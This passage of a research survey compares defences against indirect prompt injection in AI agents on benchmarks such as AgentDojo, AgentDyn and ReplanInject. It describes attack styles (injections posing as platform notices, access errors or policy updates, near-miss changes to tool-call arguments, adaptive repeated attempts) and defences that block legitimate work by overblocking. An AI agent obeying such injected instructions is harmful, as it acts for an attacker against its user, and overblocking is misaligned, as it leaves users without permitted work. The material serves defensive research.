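Costa and colleagues count 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 that require dynamic planning, and Xiang and colleagues also count 6 that need replanning or a policy update.

The larger count includes tasks that a planner can handle with prewritten branches, such as creating an event if an email asks for a meeting, but not a request to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. A defence that failed all 6 replanning tasks could still complete 94% of AgentDojo's tasks, and one that failed all 20 data-dependent tasks could complete 79%.

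AgentDojo also contains very little outside text with instructions that the agent ought to follow, so a defence can ignore every instruction in an email or on a web page and still complete almost as many tasks. Real tasks often depend on such instructions, such as the instruction to enter a sign-in code in the earlier example.

### Tasks with instructions worth following

AgentDyn has 60 tasks, 20 each in shopping, GitHub and daily life. In every task, the agent must replan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party to succeed. For example, a bank may refuse a transfer above $500 until the agent enters a code from the user's inbox, or a failed upload to GitHub may come with advice to download the latest version first. In one shopping scenario, a friend emails to ask for a new light bulb and includes their own username and password to pay for it, which is the sort of message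 a cautious filter would remove.

The tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps, and the agent chooses from about 33 tools instead of 20. Li and colleagues paired each task with each of the 9 or 10 attacker goals for its environment, which gives 560 attacked cases. They placed injections only where an outsider could plausibly write. On web pages they used advertising banners, whereas AgentDojo puts some injections in the main text of a personal website.

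They tested ten defences. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text with special delimiters | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
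| PromptGuard 2 | Classifier that discards suspicious results | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier that looks for injections | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Classifier that looks for injections | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Model trained to ignore instructions in data | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools the request doesn't seem to need | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
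| CaMeL | Fixes the plan as a program | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | Updates a policy on tool calls | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Judges each departure from a plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

With prompt sandwiching or spotlighting, the agent keeps working, but more than a quarter of the attacks still succeed. PromptGuard 2 also misses many attacks, and when it catches one, it discards the whole tool result, including anything the agent needed.

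ProtectAI, PIGuard, Tool Filter and CaMeL fail by blocking legitimate work. ProtectAI and PIGuard are classifiers, and they can't distinguish a login instruction from an attack. Tool Filter removes the email tools from a shopping task because the request doesn't mention email, so the agent can't read the code that the shop later sends to the inbox. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Its zero attack success rate adds little evidence that it is secure, because an agent that stops early may never reach the injected text.

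Progent can change its rules during a task, so its poor result is more surprising. It completed 25.0% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues found that its policy model made mistakes when it had to choose among so many tools, and the mistakes built up over a long task until the policy blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT did best among the defences that restrict the agent's actions, completing 30% to 37% of tasks with the three commercial models, compared with 52% to 60% for undefended agents. AgentDyn shares three authors with DRIFT, though the same three also worked on PIGuard, which did badly.

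Meta SecAlign, a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, came closest to a usable balance between security and task completion. The original Llama model completed only 10.0% of the tasks, so the retraining evidently improved more than security. But attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign more than four times as often as they did on AgentDojo, where the rate was 1.9%.

These results are better evidence of usefulness than of security, because the attacks used a standard AgentDojo template that newer models mostly ignore. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no defence completed 70.7% of attacked tasks, and 0.9% of the attacks succeeded, or 3.0% when Li and colleagues wrote injections to fit the scenarios. They also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a design works when the agent can ask for approval.

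### Grading tasks by what the request leaves open

ReplanInject is a harder test of security because it puts the injection inside the content that decides the plan. *Trident* sorts its 45 tasks by how much of the plan the request leaves to that content:

- In 2 tasks, the request names every action. These serve as controls.
- In 22, the request names the action, and the content settles a condition or a choice, such as whether a venue is confirmed.
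- In 18, the content decides which actions to take and how many, as in the caterer's email.
- In 3, the request says only where to look, as in "do what this email says".

The tasks use AgentDojo's tools, with new data about a fictional organisation. Each task has two attacker goals, and the attack for each goal is written in four styles. One style continues the email or file in its author's voice. The other three imitate, respectively, a notice from the platform, an access error whose suggested fix is the attack, and a message to the model that updates the agent's policy. The full set has 360 attacked runs, and the researchers repeated it three times.

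The table shows the attacked runs with the two models that were used for every system. Every request for approval was granted, including those for Progent's policy updates.

| System | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, Sonnet 4.5 | Attack success, GPT-4.1 | Attack success, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
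| Progent | 35.4% | 55.7% | 33.1% | 7.0% |
| FIDES without approvals | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 75.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 64.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

Progent's 33.1% with GPT-4.1 is far above its 4.6% on AgentDojo in the same study. Its policy model reads tool results, and here the attacker's request looks like part of the task. FIDES without approvals has the opposite problem, because label creep stops its planner from acting on what it has read.

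The same researchers looked separately at AgentDojo's 20 data-dependent tasks, which they didn't write. Under attack, Trident completed 52.7% to 64.4% of these, depending on the model, while CaMeL and FIDES without approvals completed 13.7% to 21.9%. Progent completed 76.7% with its best model, but with its worst, 14.4% of attacks succeeded.

### Why CaMeL completed so few tasks

With GPT-4.1 and no attack, CaMeL completed 10 of 135 ReplanInject runs (7.4%). Its planner writes the program before the email has been read, which probably explains only some of the failures. This order is a serious obstacle in the 21 tasks where the email's content decides the actions, but a prewritten branch should be enough in 22 others.

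*Trident* gives the reasons for failure across all 1,215 of CaMeL's runs with GPT-4.1, most of which were under attack. CaMeL completed 116. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information the program needed. The remaining 148 runs failed for other reasons.

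So policy refusals account for about half of the failures. In this test, a blocked call ended CaMeL's run, whereas Trident, Progent and one version of FIDES could ask for approval and always got it. CaMeL also used the policies its developers had written for AgentDojo, while Trident used policies written for these benchmarks (although it performed almost as well with generic ones). If a user could have approved the blocked calls, CaMeL would probably have completed more of the tasks that involve only a choice, but it would still have had trouble with the caterer's email.

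### Where reading the text helps

With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of attacked runs and Trident completed 64.4%. The whole difference comes from the 18 tasks in which the actions to take depend on the content. On the other 27 tasks, Trident completed 89.5% and FIDES 88.6%. These and the overall scores imply that FIDES completed about 55% of the 18 tasks and Trident about 27%.

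FIDES does better on these tasks because its planner reads the text. When approvals are available, it can then ask the user to approve each blocked call and continue. It read free text derived from untrusted data in 90% of its runs with Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that strict isolation reduces task completion the most on the tasks that most need replanning, at least with a capable model. With GPT-4.1, FIDES completed far fewer tasks than Trident, even though its planner read such text in 73% of runs.

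The extra successes depend on the user. After the planner has read an injection, the user's review is the only check left, and the formal guarantee for FIDES doesn't cover calls that the user approves. In Trident, an approved call must still satisfy the administrator's root policy. FIDES also asked for approval about twice per run on the 18 tasks. When each run was limited to one approval, FIDES lost its lead, completing 54.7% of tasks to Trident's 57.3%.

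### How far to trust the comparison

The researchers who built Trident also built ReplanInject, and their definition of a good task matches what Trident does well. That doesn't make the results wrong, and they published the case in which FIDES wins. But an independent team might have chosen other tasks, given CaMeL a way to ask for help, or tested Prudentia. No one has tested Prudentia or DRIFT on ReplanInject, and the ten defences tested on AgentDyn include neither FIDES nor Trident, so the two benchmarks can't be combined into one ranking.

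The simulated users are extreme. One approves everything, and the other rejects every request that names the attacker's target, such as the attacker's bank account. With the second user, no ReplanInject attack succeeded on Trident or on FIDES with approvals, but 5.8% to 11.9% succeeded on Progent, because a user can approve a broader policy without seeing the call that the attacker will make with it. The experiments on approval prompts described earlier suggest that real users are much closer to the one who approves everything.

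The largest gap is that the researchers deliberately left out the strongest current models. Someone choosing a system today also needs to know whether a current model needs the defence at all.

### Whether better-trained models make isolation unnecessary

On AgentDojo, Sonnet 4.5 with no defence resisted all 909 attacks and completed 86.8% of the attacked tasks. With the same model, Trident completed 82.4% and CaMeL 50.8%. Isolation had no successful attacks to prevent, and it lowered task completion by about 4 points with Trident and 36 with CaMeL.

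People who try to break these models also usually fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks reused from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

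A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when the attacker can try again. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, automated the repeated attempts. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent has just made its last tool call for the user, and the result contains an injection. The attacker wants the agent to make one particular call to an unrelated tool, such as one that records someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams wrote injections, tested them, and shared notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 tests per scenario. The table shows how many scenarios each model resisted when Gemini 4 Argon ran the search.

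| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted, 150 tests | Scenarios resisted, full search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacker's ability matters as much as the defender's. When weaker Gemini models searched for attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted them in every scenario for the first 150 tests. Training that protects a model now may therefore fail against more capable attackers later. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should not rely on hardening the model alone.

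Their test favours the attacker in several ways. The researchers switched off Gemini's external protections, and they gave the search partial credit when the agent called the right tool with the wrong arguments, which a real attacker would seldom know had happened. The unwanted calls were also mostly harmless, so a model's only reason to refuse them was that the user hadn't asked for them. In a smaller test on AgentDojo's malicious goals, using Gemini 3.6 Flash with its usual protections on, a version of the search succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tests.

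### Attacks that resemble the task

Sonnet 4.5's different results on AgentDojo and ReplanInject suggest that it is also vulnerable to injected requests that look like part of the job. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer models. They added injections to tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, with instructions for an action close to the correct one. If the user wants a recurring payment of 50.0, the injected instruction is to set the amount to 51.0, or to set the start date one day later. If the user wants to star a GitHub repository (mark it as a favourite), the instruction is to star a different one, or to delete the right one first.

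The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Standard" means the benchmark's original attacker goals, "wrong" means an incorrect call similar to the correct one, and "harmful" means a similar call that breaks the researchers' harm policy.

| Model | AgentDojo, standard | AgentDojo, wrong | AgentDojo, harmful | AgentDyn, standard | AgentDyn, wrong | AgentDyn, harmful |
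|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 32.0% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 16.8% | 4.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 21.1% |

Some of the difference comes from scoring, because the standard attacks had to change the simulated environment, while the others only had to produce the tool call the attacker wanted. Many of these calls would also do little damage. But nobody adapted these injections to any model, and each case allowed only three attempts, so the results show that training against obvious hijacking doesn't fully protect against small changes to a legitimate action.

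They are weaker evidence for isolation than they appear, because a quarantined model that reads the injection can still return 51.0 instead of 50.0. Isolation would more reliably stop an injection from deleting a repository, because a planner working only from the request has no reason to make that tool call. Gong and colleagues tested only models without a separate defence, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

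Training and isolation can also be combined, since any isolated design can use a hardened model in each role. The missing experiment is to attack an isolated agent, built on a current model and given tasks like ReplanInject's, with a search as strong as the one Kurakin and colleagues used.

### Defences under attackers that adapt

The case for isolation also needs stronger tests. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences that work inside the model or filter its input. The original papers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences, but most failed more than 90% of the time once the attacker adapted to them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues argued that researchers were now testing defences outside the model in the same misleading way, with attacks written before the defences existed.

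The AutoDojo experiments by Ma and colleagues are the broadest test so far, covering ten defences. Filters lost the most protection. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attack success rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which uses a language model to remove injections. PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half with every model.

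Progent, DRIFT and CaMeL resisted the attacks much better, but CaMeL lost the most performance with four of the five models. The study shares authors with DRIFT, PIGuard and ROPE, so its ranking of those three deserves some caution.

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the request leaves open. With no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to find a detail such as the amount, and 87.5% when the content determined the action. Filters seemed to remove this pattern, but it returned with the adaptive attack, which succeeded against PIGuard in 17.3% of fully specified cases and 54.2% of cases where the content determined the action. When the content determines the action, an injection can pass as ordinary data, as with the false bill described earlier.

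With the three models in the main comparison, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of task. Progent and DRIFT often do this by allowing only read-only tools, and AgentDyn shows that this restriction can make agents complete fewer tasks when every task is open-ended.

Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent, described earlier, is much smaller. They excluded one of AgentDojo's four environments, and in another, no attack worked even without a defence, because the small model answered the user's question and ignored the injected request. The result therefore comes from only two environments, with eight user tasks each.

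They call for an attack that stays within the actions a policy already allows, such as branch steering, which worked well against CaMeL-NOVA.
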